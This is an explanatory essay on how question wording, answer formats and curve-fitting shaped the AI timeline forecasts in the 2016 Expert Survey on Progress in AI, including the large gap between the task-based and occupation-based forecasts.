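# How question wording changed the timelines in the 2016 expert survey on AI progress

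## What the 2016 survey asked and how answers became dates

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked specialists when machines would be able to do all the work that people do. It described that point in two similar ways, once in terms of tasks and once in terms of occupations. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first within 45 years and the second within 122 years. Respondents asked for the probability of an event by a given year also gave later forecasts than those asked for the year matching a given probability. Any year in which "the experts" expect human-level AI therefore depends on how the organisers worded their questions and how they turned the answers into a single date.

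Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival and effects of advanced AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two of the main machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the main results in a journal article, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), and the organisers put fuller results on an AI Impacts web page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

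### The two definitions

Most respondents got a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The organisers deliberately set this bar high. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked only about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues point out that this lower standard should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

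The remaining respondents answered questions about occupations. The survey counted an occupation as fully automatable once machines "could be built to carry out the task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can, and it defined "full automation of labor" (FAOL) as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable".

For both definitions, the survey instructed respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Under the second instruction, surgery is automatable if a machine could operate on patients better and more cheaply than any surgeon, even if no hospital would buy the machine.

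The two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions. The HLMI question stood alone and included the assumption that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The occupations block contained no such assumption. Respondents were first asked for forecasts about four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then asked to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and to give a forecast for it. The question about all occupations came after these.

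### The random split and the two answer forms

The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and each respondent saw only a random part of it, so chance decided whether a person got the HLMI question or the occupations block. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the group's report on a 2023 repeat of the survey, gives the 2016 groups as 259 people for HLMI and 97 for FAOL, so the occupations figure rests on far fewer people. (These add up to 356, slightly more than the 352 in the original article.) The organisers could also extrapolate a forecast indirectly from how far each respondent's own subfield had come and how long that had taken, but neither comparison uses this third method.

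The organisers also randomly split respondents between two answer formats. Half received the fixed-probabilities form, in which they were given three probabilities and filled in the number of years until each is reached. The other half received the fixed-years form, in which they were given three dates and filled in the probabilities.

| | Fixed-probabilities form | Fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|
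| HLMI | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance in 10, 20 and 40 years |
| Full automation of labor | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |

The 40 in the top row is a mistake. AI Impacts says it was a typo for 50, and the organisers left it in later rounds to keep the answers comparable. As a result, the probabilities respondents typed for HLMI and FAOL can be compared directly at 10 and 20 years but not at the furthest date. The journal article's appendix gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, which does not match the questionnaire.

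Earlier surveys about human-level AI had given respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, while psychologists who study forecasting had tended to give fixed years and ask for probabilities. The organisers had no firm reason to prefer either form, so they used both.

### From three answers to a curve

Both forms rely on a cumulative distribution, which gives a person's probability that HLMI will have arrived by each future year. Plotted by year, these probabilities form a curve that starts near zero and rises. The curve can level off but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants nonetheless gave probabilities that fell over time, and the organisers threw those answers out.

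A hypothetical respondent might put a 10% chance on HLMI within 15 years, 50% within 40 years and 90% within 100 years. These answers are three points on her curve, and the difference in height between two points is the chance she gives HLMI of arriving between those dates. She gives 40% to the 25 years from year 15 to year 40, and another 40% to the 60 years after that. The remaining 10% covers everything beyond 100 years, including the possibility that HLMI never arrives.

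In the fixed-probabilities form, a respondent is given 10%, 50% and 90% and enters the matching numbers of years, say 15, 40 and 100. In the fixed-years form, she is given 10, 20 and 40 years and enters the probabilities. If her beliefs are the same, she has to enter 50% for 40 years and something between 10% and 50% for 20 years. A smooth curve through her three answers to the first form suggests about 20% for 20 years and about 5% for 10 years. She would enter different numbers in the two forms, but all her answers would lie on the same curve. In this sense, Grace and colleagues call the two forms logically equivalent, except that they sample different points.

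Each respondent gave only three points, but the organisers needed a probability for every year. Adamczewski (2024) explains why in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities, so their answers can't be pooled directly, but full curves can be.

The organisers therefore fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. The gamma is a standard family of curves for waiting times. It starts at zero, has no upper limit on how long the wait may be, and has two adjustable numbers: a shape *k*, which governs how the probability is spread around the typical date, and a scale *θ*, which stretches or squeezes the whole curve along the time axis. The probability of arrival by year *t* is

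F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. For each respondent a computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the three answers, by the method of least squares: at each answer, take the gap between the probability in the answer and the height of the curve, square it, add up the three squares, and make the total as small as possible. The procedure is the same for both answer forms, because each answer is a pair consisting of a year and a probability, whichever of the two the respondent supplied.

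The best-fitting curve for the invented respondent has a shape of about 2.1 and a scale of about 23 years. It gives roughly 12% at year 15, 48% at year 40 and 92% at year 100, and it crosses 50% at about 41 years, compared with her answer of 40. The fit is close here, but a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points. Respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers, so they had no chance to object to them.

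### From many curves to one year

Finally, the organisers combined the individual curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year. With *n* respondents, the aggregate forecast is G(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t))/n. The published date is the year at which this curve crosses 50%. The aggregate can be read as the beliefs of someone who will pick one respondent at random and adopt that person's forecast. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes it as an equal mixture of everyone's distributions.

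An example with two respondents shows what the averaging does. Suppose A gives HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years, and B gives it an even chance of arriving within 80. Suppose also that both have gamma curves with shape 1, the simplest case. The chance that HLMI has still not arrived then halves every 20 years for A and every 80 years for B.

| Years from now | A's probability | B's probability | Average |
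|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 8% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 16% | 33% |
| 37 | 72% | 27% | 50% |
| 50 | 82% | 35% | 59% |
| 80 | 94% | 50% | 72% |

The average crosses 50% at about 37 years, a date neither A nor B named. A considers HLMI likely by then and B considers it unlikely. The 37-year figure differs from the midpoint of their two dates, which is 50 years, because the method averages probabilities at a given year rather than years at a given probability. The 45 years for HLMI and the 122 years for FAOL are also crossing points, so neither is necessarily a typical respondent's answer, although either may be close to one.

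The organisers had no clear evidence on whether the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities form gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged over both to produce the published HLMI curve.

In the article, Grace and colleagues use "median" for the year at which an averaged curve reaches 50%. AI Impacts also gives raw medians, meaning the middle answer to a single question, using the answers as people typed them. A raw median involves no fitted curve or averaging, but it exists only for the years and probabilities on the questionnaire, and for one answer form at a time.

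### Framing effects and the random split

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by the wording of a question when its content stays the same. If patients respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate, the wording is responsible, because the two figures give the same information. Grace and colleagues, in the 2024 report, think such effects are more likely when the question is complex, and the question of when machines will surpass people at everything is very complex.

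The definition fits the two answer forms well, because a year for a given probability and a probability for a given year describe the same curve. It is harder to apply to the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL). If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap between 45 and 122 years is a framing effect. But if an occupation is more than the tasks that make it up, they are different events, and part of the gap could reflect real differences in when respondents expected each one.

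To detect such effects, the organisers split respondents at random so that the groups who saw different versions would be otherwise alike. The survey also contains a comparison that shows the problem with groups that aren't random. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia put an even chance of HLMI 30 years away, and those who took it in North America put it 74 years away. This gap might reflect education, subfield, or other things that vary with place. Random assignment should give each version about the same mix of Asian and North American degrees, optimists and pessimists, and senior and junior researchers. Chance still produces some difference between the groups, especially when they are small, so the results from the 97 people in the occupations group call for caution. But a gap much larger than chance would produce has to come from the questions.

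Because respondents were assigned to versions at random, a difference in their answers can be attributed to the versions as a whole, but not to any one feature. The two answer forms differ in little besides what the respondent has to fill in. The HLMI question and the occupations block differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". They also differ in the assumption about scientific activity, and the occupations block asks about specific jobs first. Random assignment cannot separate the effects of these differences. No respondent answered both versions of a question, so the survey can show that groups of similar experts gave inconsistent forecasts, but not that any single expert held inconsistent forecasts.

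## Forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations

The organisers asked about human-level AI in more than one way because they expected any single wording to bias the answers, without knowing how. AI Impacts describes the aim as reducing noise from "unknown framing biases". The questions about tasks and about occupations produced dates decades apart, so the wording did matter, and the dates came in an order that the definitions seem to rule out.

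### The aggregate forecasts

Grace and colleagues averaged the fitted curves and got these results, counted from 2016:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 9 years (2025) | 45 years (2061) |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 20 years (2036) | 122 years (2138) |
| Difference | 11 years | 77 years |

The curve for all occupations (FAOL) is later than the curve for all tasks (HLMI), and it also rises more slowly. It takes 102 years to go from 10% to 50% probability, while the HLMI curve takes 36.

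The difference at 50% is sometimes given as about 75 years instead of 77, for two unrelated reasons. The article's abstract rounds 122 years to 120, and 120 minus 45 is 75. A later recalculation also puts FAOL at 2136 instead of 2138, which is 75 years after 2061. Grace and colleagues keep 2138 in their 2024 report. Revisions of this size are ordinary, and the same report updates the 2022 survey's HLMI year from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. Only 97 people were in the occupations group, so a difference of two years is not meaningful.

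The 122-year figure depends on the fitted curves, though. Half of that group answered in the fixed-years form, where the furthest date in the occupations block was 50 years away, so their probabilities beyond 50 years come from the curves and not from the respondents. The raw medians avoid this problem.

### What respondents typed

AI Impacts published the raw median for each question. The table lists occupations roughly from the earliest forecast to the latest, with HLMI at the bottom for comparison.

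| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Occupation among the last to be automated | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
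| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (in 40 years) |

The left half of the table comes from the fixed-probabilities form and the right half from the fixed-years form. Each respondent named their own "last" occupation, so the row for last occupations mixes forecasts about many different jobs.

In the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. The gap between these medians is 50 years, well short of the 77 years in the aggregate forecasts. The gap is 35 years at the 10% level and 100 years at the 90% level. At all three levels, the median FAOL answer is at least twice the median HLMI answer.

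The difference was most striking in the fixed-years form, where the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. AI Impacts calls this "a factor of a thousand". The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the FAOL median because that median is close to zero. If about half of the 97 people in the occupations group got this form, the 0.01% is the median of fewer than 50 answers, many of them zero or nearly so. If it had been 0.1%, the factor would have been a hundred, and if it had been 0%, as it was for the last occupation, the ratio would have been undefined. In each case respondents would have expressed nearly the same belief, that FAOL within 20 years is very unlikely.

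The furthest dates give a more reliable comparison. The median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%, and the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 3%. The HLMI question said 40 years by mistake, but the chance of HLMI within 50 years can't be lower than the chance within 40, so the ratio at 50 years is at least ten. Unlike the factor of a thousand, this ratio doesn't depend on how people round tiny probabilities.

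The aggregate forecast also gives FAOL a 10% chance within 20 years, while the median typed answer for 20 years was 0.01%. The two figures can differ this much because a few high answers can raise the average without changing the median. If nine people answer 0% and a tenth answers 100%, the average is 10% and the median is 0%. Adamczewski found this pattern in the FAOL forecasts from 2023. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pulled the average far above the median. The 2016 answers were probably skewed in a similar way.

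### Whether the FAOL median is 90 or 100 years

Two sources give different figures for the median number of years until FAOL reaches 50% probability. AI Impacts gives 90, while Grace and colleagues give 100 in a table of median responses in their article's appendix. The 100 was already in the first version of the article, from May 2017, so it is not an error introduced later. AI Impacts reproduces the article's table near the top of its results page but gives 90 further down, without commenting on the difference.

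The 90-year figure is more likely to be right. The article gives 50, 100 and 200 years for the three probability levels, which are the medians AI Impacts lists for the last occupation. That question came immediately before the FAOL question, so somebody could easily have copied the wrong row. AI Impacts also uses 90 in its written discussion of the result, so the number on that page is not just a typing error in a table.

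The two figures might, however, come from slightly different sets of cleaned answers. People asked about the distant future also tend to type round numbers, so in a group of fewer than 50, one or two answers can move the median from 90 to 100. Only the individual responses could show whether 90 or 100 is right. If it is 100, the raw gap at 50% is 60 years instead of 50.

### Why FAOL should not come after HLMI

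On either figure, the order of the two forecasts is the wrong way round. AI Impacts states flatly that HLMI is "logically required to be after full automation of labor". The argument has five steps, which rely on the wording in the AI Impacts printout of the questionnaire:

1. By definition, HLMI covers every task.
2. Every occupation is either one large, complicated task or a bundle of smaller ones. A surgeon's work, for example, includes examining patients, deciding whether to operate, operating, and explaining the risks to a family.
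3. If machines can do each task in a bundle better and more cheaply, they can do the whole bundle better and more cheaply. Coordinating the tasks is not left over for humans, because coordination is itself a task.
4. The two definitions share the same exemptions, so a job feature that HLMI leaves out can't come back in and delay FAOL.
5. The HLMI question asks when HLMI will exist, whereas FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" for any occupation. Machines that already exist could evidently be built, so FAOL is, if anything, the easier condition to meet.

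FAOL must therefore arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because some tasks may not be part of any occupation, and machines might automate every occupation before they master those tasks.

The step from events to probabilities is short. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures. If HLMI has arrived by 2061 in fifty of them, then FAOL has arrived by 2061 in at least the same fifty, and perhaps in a few more. For any year *t*, then,

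P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The probability of FAOL by any given date must be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by that date. If this holds for each respondent's forecast, it also holds for the average. An aggregate forecast that gives HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years should therefore give FAOL at least a 50% chance within 45 years. The survey's FAOL forecast doesn't reach 50% until 122 years, which is 77 years later.

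The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is also the step that people most often dispute. In the 2024 report, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". They conclude, more cautiously than AI Impacts did, that reaching HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. Even that weaker claim does not fit a gap of 77 years. The argument also assumes that both forecasts are about the same future, but only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who thought a disruption likely could consistently forecast a later date for FAOL.

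Nobody answered both questions, so the contradiction is between two groups. But because respondents were split at random, the HLMI group's answers are a fair estimate of what the FAOL group would have answered about HLMI. If every respondent had been disposed to answer both questions consistently, the average FAOL forecast should have been no later than the average HLMI forecast, apart from sampling error. A sampling error that large would have been surprising, and the gap stayed above sixty years in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. So many respondents would probably have given inconsistent forecasts if asked the two questions separately, though they might well have corrected themselves if they had seen the questions side by side.

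### Other forecasts in the wrong order

The same argument applies to any single occupation, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do that job. The article's aggregate dates for three of the four named occupations are consistent with this: 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons, all earlier than 2061 for HLMI.

The forecasts for AI researchers are also inconsistent with those for HLMI. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities form gave 50 years for an even chance of automating AI research as a job, 10 years later than the median for HLMI. The median chance within 20 years was 1% for the AI researcher and 10% for HLMI. Taken together, these answers imply a period in which machines outperform people at every task but can't replace AI researchers. This inconsistency is in some ways clearer than the gap between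 the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because "all occupations" invites respondents to think of unusual jobs that might resist automation for a very long time, such as priest or prime minister, while "AI researcher" is one job that the respondents knew from the inside. As with the FAOL gap, different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is between groups.

The HLMI date agrees with the forecasts for narrow tasks and conflicts only with those for occupations. The survey asked about 32 tasks, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, and gave each respondent a random few. The latest aggregate date for any of them is 43 years, for proving mathematical theorems that top journals would publish, compared with 45 years for HLMI. AI Impacts warns that the article's published timeline puts narrow tasks, occupations and HLMI on one axis, although they come from three sets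 of questions. A reader could conclude from it that AI research is harder to automate than mathematical research, when the timeline compares a job in AI with a single task in mathematics. AI Impacts adds that a task should come earlier than a similar-sounding job even without a framing effect, because the job involves more.

The answers about occupations contain another anomaly. The median forecast for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for the occupation that respondents expected to be among the last automated, but 90 years for all occupations. All occupations include the one each respondent had just named, so FAOL can't come before that occupation is automated.

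This time the same people answered both questions, so one person's answers could contradict each other. If every respondent had put FAOL at or after the automation of their chosen occupation, the FAOL median would also have been at or after the occupation median, because raising some numbers in a list can't lower its median. Either some respondents put FAOL before the automation of their chosen occupation, or a few people answered only one of the two questions and the medians come from slightly different groups.

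The evidence for this anomaly is much weaker than for the others. It depends on the FAOL median being 90. If the article's 100 is correct, the two rows are identical and the anomaly disappears. In the fixed-years form, the median chances within 50 years are 3.5% for the last occupation and 3% for FAOL, which is the right order. At 20 years they are 0% and 0.01%, which is slightly the wrong order. Carelessness at the end of a block of questions could explain all this, so it is weak evidence of what the respondents believed.

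### The gap by region

The difference between respondents with Asian and North American first degrees also appears in the answers to the occupations questions. The figures below are years from 2016 until each group's aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

| | Asia | North America | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
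| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |
| FAOL | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 |
| HLMI | 30 | 74 | 44 |

The two groups nearly agree about truck drivers and differ most on the broadest questions. Respondents with European degrees fall between them on FAOL, at 131 years, but give the shortest forecast of the three for AI researchers, at 80 years.

The survey also assigned the questions at random within each region, so the regional figures give a rough check on the main result. FAOL comes 74 years after HLMI in the Asian group and about 95 years after it in the North American group, so the gap does not come from one pessimistic part of the sample. The question also affected forecasts more than region did. Asian respondents gave much earlier forecasts than North Americans on both general questions, yet the Asian forecast for FAOL (104 years) is 30 years later than the North American forecast for HLMI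 (74 years).

The regional subgroups are small, with 68 Asian and 64 North American respondents for HLMI by the organisers' count. If the occupations group had the same mix of regions as the whole sample, each regional FAOL figure comes from only 25 to 30 people. In the Asian column, the AI researcher (109 years) comes after full automation (104 years), which is impossible because full automation includes AI researchers. Gamma curves fitted separately can cross even when the underlying answers are in the right order, so a five-year difference more than a century out may come from the fitting. The gap between HLMI and the AI researcher, which is 79 years in the Asian group and about 50 in the North American one, is much harder to explain by the fitting.

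## Answers given as dates and answers given as probabilities

The two forms of the HLMI question differ in little except the kind of number the respondent types. One asks "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% or 90% probability of HLMI, and the other asks "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts (2022) kept this wording in its questionnaire for the 2022 repeat.

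The fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, but the fixed-years group gave a median chance of 30% for HLMI within 40 years.

If the two groups held similar beliefs, these two medians should match. Half of the fixed-probabilities group gave 40 years or fewer for a 50% chance, which implies a chance of at least 50% within 40 years. About half of the fixed-years group should therefore have answered 50% or more, making their median about 50%. Instead, at least half of them answered 30% or less. This argument doesn't apply to averages, which can differ between the two question forms even when everyone's answers are consistent.

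The typo in the HLMI question makes this comparison easier. The mistaken date of 40 years is also the fixed-probabilities group's median for a 50% chance, so the two groups' answers at that date can be compared directly. The fixed-probabilities group reached a 10% chance at 15 years and the fixed-years group at 20. (The article's appendix gives 25 years for the fixed-years group, which would make the gap ten years instead of five.) For a 30% chance, a straight line between the fixed-probabilities medians gives 27 or 28 years, compared with 40 in the fixed-years form. By this rough measure, asking for dates shortened the HLMI forecast by 25% for a 10% chance and by about 30% for a 30% chance.

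### Pilots and online workers

The organisers had seen the same pattern before they sent out the survey. Grace and colleagues mention framing effects in their pilot studies. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, a blog post that accompanied the first version of the article, writes that the fixed-years form produced later dates for most of the questions they tried on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. *Chance date bias*, by AI Impacts, reports that AI experts and Mechanical Turk workers both "consistently gave later probability distributions" when asked for the chance of an event by a given year.

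The pilot results are reported without effect sizes, so they support the direction of the effect and little more. But they make it less likely that the organisers noticed a chance difference in the 2016 data and came up with an explanation afterwards. Most Mechanical Turk workers are presumably not AI specialists, so the effect probably does not depend on knowing the field.

### The regression

Grace and colleagues tested in their appendix whether chance could have produced the gap between the medians. They used a robust regression, which gives extreme forecasts less weight. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, as forecast by each respondent. They estimated how it varied with gender, citation count, seniority, region of first degree and answer form, holding the other four fixed each time.

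| | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value | Years until HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities form, compared with fixed-years | −0.341 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 29% fewer |
| First degree in Europe, compared with Asia | 0.518 | 0.215 | 0.016 | 68% more |
| First degree in North America, compared with Asia | 1.050 | 0.208 | below 0.001 | 186% more |

Because the regression works with logarithms, each coefficient stands for a multiplication. For the answer form, e^(−0.341) is about 0.71, so the same kind of person gave a date 29% nearer in the fixed-probabilities form. A 95% range for the coefficient runs 1.96 standard errors either way:

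−0.341 ± 1.96 × 0.168 = −0.670 to −0.011.

Converted back, that range puts the date 1% to 49% nearer, so the effect could nearly halve the forecast time or be too small to matter.

The regional results suggest that −0.341 describes the whole switch from one form to the other, although this is open to doubt because, according to the appendix, the authors "standardized inputs". Read the same way, the North American coefficient implies dates 2.9 times as far off as the Asian ones, which is close to the ratio of 2.5 between the two regions' aggregate forecasts (74 years and 30 years). If the authors had also rescaled the yes-or-no variables, the implied ratio would be far too large.

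Forecasts are 29% shorter in the fixed-probabilities form, so the difference in years is larger for people with longer forecasts. For a man of average seniority and citation count with a first degree in Asia, the coefficients imply about 38 years in the fixed-years form and 27 in the fixed-probabilities form, a difference of 11 years. For a similar man with a first degree in North America, they imply 110 and 78, a difference of 32 years.

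The dates differ much more by region than by answer form. Moving from Asia to North America multiplies the date by 2.9, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 4.3, while moving from the fixed-probabilities form to the fixed-years form multiplies it by 1.4. The cause of the regional gap is unclear because the organisers could not assign regions. The gap between forms is less certain, but if it is real then the form caused it, because the organisers assigned the forms at random.

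A p-value of 0.044 means that if the form of the question made no difference, a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur about 4 times in 100. That would be weak evidence for a surprising claim, but the pilot results were already in the same direction, so it seems reasonable to take this result as confirming what the organisers expected.

A second weakness is that people in the fixed-years form never gave a date for a 50% chance. For someone who answered 1%, 10% and 30%, that date comes from extending a fitted curve beyond 40 years, so the coefficient could partly reflect the curves. But in the raw medians, which involve no curves, the HLMI dates are 25% to 30% nearer in the fixed-probabilities form. This is close to the estimated 29%, so the fitting is unlikely to have created the effect.

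Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee were not convinced by the 2016 result. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of people who attended three AI conferences in 2018, they write that "there was thought to be a difference" between the two answer forms, but that there was "no statistical analysis to support this conclusion". They are wrong about the article by Grace and colleagues, because the regression appears in the 2018 journal version and was already in the first version of May 2017, with the same coefficient. It is easy to miss because the article mentions it when discussing region, seniority and citations, while the passage on the two answer forms refers only to a chart.

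The objection is stronger for the questions that weren't about HLMI. The article reports framing effects in all the prediction questions, but the regression covers only the one about HLMI. For the occupations and narrow tasks, readers have to rely on the published medians.

### The occupations

AI Impacts published a chart of the median answers for HLMI and the six occupation questions, and commented beneath it that the fixed-years versions "universally produce later timelines". Readers can check this directly in the chart's data wherever a fixed-probabilities median falls on one of the dates in the fixed-years form. For example, if the median answer for when truck drivers would have a 90% chance of being automatable was 20 years, the median chance the other group gave for 20 years should also be 90%.

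| | Date | Chance implied by the fixed-probabilities medians | Median chance in the fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| Occupation among the last to be automated | 50 years | 10% | 3.5% |
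| FAOL | 50 years | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 50% | 30% |

The fixed-years chance is lower in eight of the nine rows and equal in the other, so "universally" is fair for these seven questions. The HLMI gap is far from the widest. The widest gaps, 40 percentage points each, are for surgeons and AI researchers at 50 years. Respondents knew AI research better than any of the other jobs, yet the group asked for dates put the chance that machines could do it by then at 50%, and the group asked for probabilities put it at 10%.

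### The 32 narrow tasks

In her blog post, Grace writes that dates were later in the fixed-years form for "most of the tasks and occupations", which is a weaker claim than the comment under the chart. "Most" is more accurate because the pattern did not hold for all of the 32 narrow tasks.

Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year. Each researcher got four tasks. Between 24 and 52 people considered each task, split between the two question forms, so each median comes from roughly 12 to 26 answers. In samples that small, a few unusual answers can noticeably shift the median.

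Fifteen tasks had a fixed-probabilities median of exactly 10 years for a 50% chance. If the question form made no difference, the fixed-years group should have given them a 50% chance within 10 years. That group gave less than 50% for seven of them, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three. The seven include composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 (27.5%) and working out the physical laws of a virtual world (20%). The three are transcribing speech (65%), imitating a particular singer (60%) and assembling any LEGO set (57.5%). Even if the form had no effect, at least seven of the ten tasks that differed from 50% would fall below it about one time in six, so these tasks are only weak evidence that the fixed-years form produced later timelines at the 50% level.

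It is much stronger at the 90% level. Six tasks had a fixed-probabilities median of 10 years for a 90% chance, and the fixed-years group gave none of them more than 70%:

| | Chance within 10 years, fixed-years form |
|---|---|
| Beat the best human StarCraft 2 players | 70% |
| Fold laundry | 55% |
| Learn to sort long lists of numbers | 50% |
| Answer factual questions using the internet | 50% |
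| Provide telephone banking | 40% |
| Beat human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 40% |

The same comparison is possible wherever the median answer, when the question asks for a date, matches one of the dates set in the question that asks for a probability. This happens in 36 cases across the 32 tasks, grouped below by probability level.

| Level in the fixed-probabilities form | Cases | Fixed-years chance lower (later forecast) | Equal | Fixed-years chance higher (earlier forecast) |
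|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 17 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 90% | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 36 | 24 | 6 | 6 |

At the 90% level, the fixed-years forecast is later in 14 of 16 cases. If each case were a fair coin toss, that would happen about once in 500 tries. The cases are not fully independent, though, because each person answered for four tasks. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that respondents to the 2023 survey kept the same answer form throughout. If the 2016 survey worked that way too, a chance surplus of cautious people in the fixed-years group would have pushed many tasks later at once. But it would also have pushed them later at the 50% level, where the pattern is much weaker.

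The six exact ties at the 50% level probably overstate the agreement between the groups. People like round numbers such as 10 years and 50%. If many respondents gave one of these answers without much thought, the medians could match even if the other answers differed.

Comparing only exact matches leaves out some of the largest gaps. In one task, a system has to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 90% chance of this at a median of 19.5 years, which implies at least a 90% chance within 20 years, since the chance cannot fall with a later deadline. Respondents given fixed years put the chance within 20 years at a median of 25%.

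Under this rule, the fixed-years median is too low to fit the other group's answers on at least one date for 27 of the 32 tasks. For two of those 27, LEGO and imitating a singer, it is also too high on another date, so the groups disagree more about the shape of the curve than about when AI will manage the task. For three tasks (playing Angry Birds, reading text aloud and matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition), the two sets of medians are compatible on every date. For the last two, transcribing speech and translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel document, the fixed-years group gave earlier forecasts. These five tasks have little in common, and there are too few answers behind each median to infer why they differ from the rest.

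The difference at high probabilities also appears in the 28 tasks that the fixed-probabilities group gave at least a 90% chance of being achieved within 20 years. The fixed-years group gave 21 of these tasks less than a 90% chance over the same period, and its median across all 28 was about 72%.

The labels in the fixed-probabilities version of the task questions may have contributed to this. That version described the three levels as "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance (50%)" and "a high chance (90%)". A respondent who paid more attention to the words than to the number might give the date by which a task is merely likely, which would be too early for 90%. The HLMI question had no such labels, and its gap appears at the lower levels too.

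A later date at the 90% level can mean that people expect the event later, or only that they are less sure of it. AI Impacts describes the fixed-years curves in its chart as "consistently a little flatter", which fits the second reading. A flatter curve should also start earlier, but the task data can hardly test this, because the fixed-probabilities median for a 10% chance was five years or less for 28 of the 32 tasks, while the earliest date in the fixed-years form was 10 years. For surgeons, FAOL and the last occupation, the fixed-years group gave a lower chance even at the date when the other group gave only 10%, and for HLMI the 10% point comes five years later in the fixed-years form. So forecasts about distant events seem to move later as a whole. For tasks that respondents expected within a decade or two, the form may mostly have changed how much confidence they were willing to express.

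### Comparing the 2016 survey with earlier ones

The earlier surveys that people usually compare with this one asked for dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked respondents by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI. Respondents chose any year up to 5000 or ticked a box for "never". The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The paper also describes a 2011 survey of 35 people at a conference, by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which used the same three probabilities and got a median of 2050 for the 50% probability.

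The 2016 figure to compare with the earlier surveys is the raw median of 40 years, or 2056. The better-known figure of 45 years, or 2061, averages over both answer forms, and half of its respondents answered a kind of question that the earlier surveys never asked. It also comes from an averaged curve, whereas the earlier surveys reported the median of the respondents' own dates. Compared with Müller and Bostrom's 2040, experts' forecasts appear to have moved 16 years later using the 40-year figure and 21 years later using the 45-year figure. The extra five years come from comparing two different statistics.

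Grace and the journal article make the same choice and give the comparable date as 2057. Forty years after the 2016 survey is 2056, so they may have counted from 2017, but the one-year difference doesn't matter.

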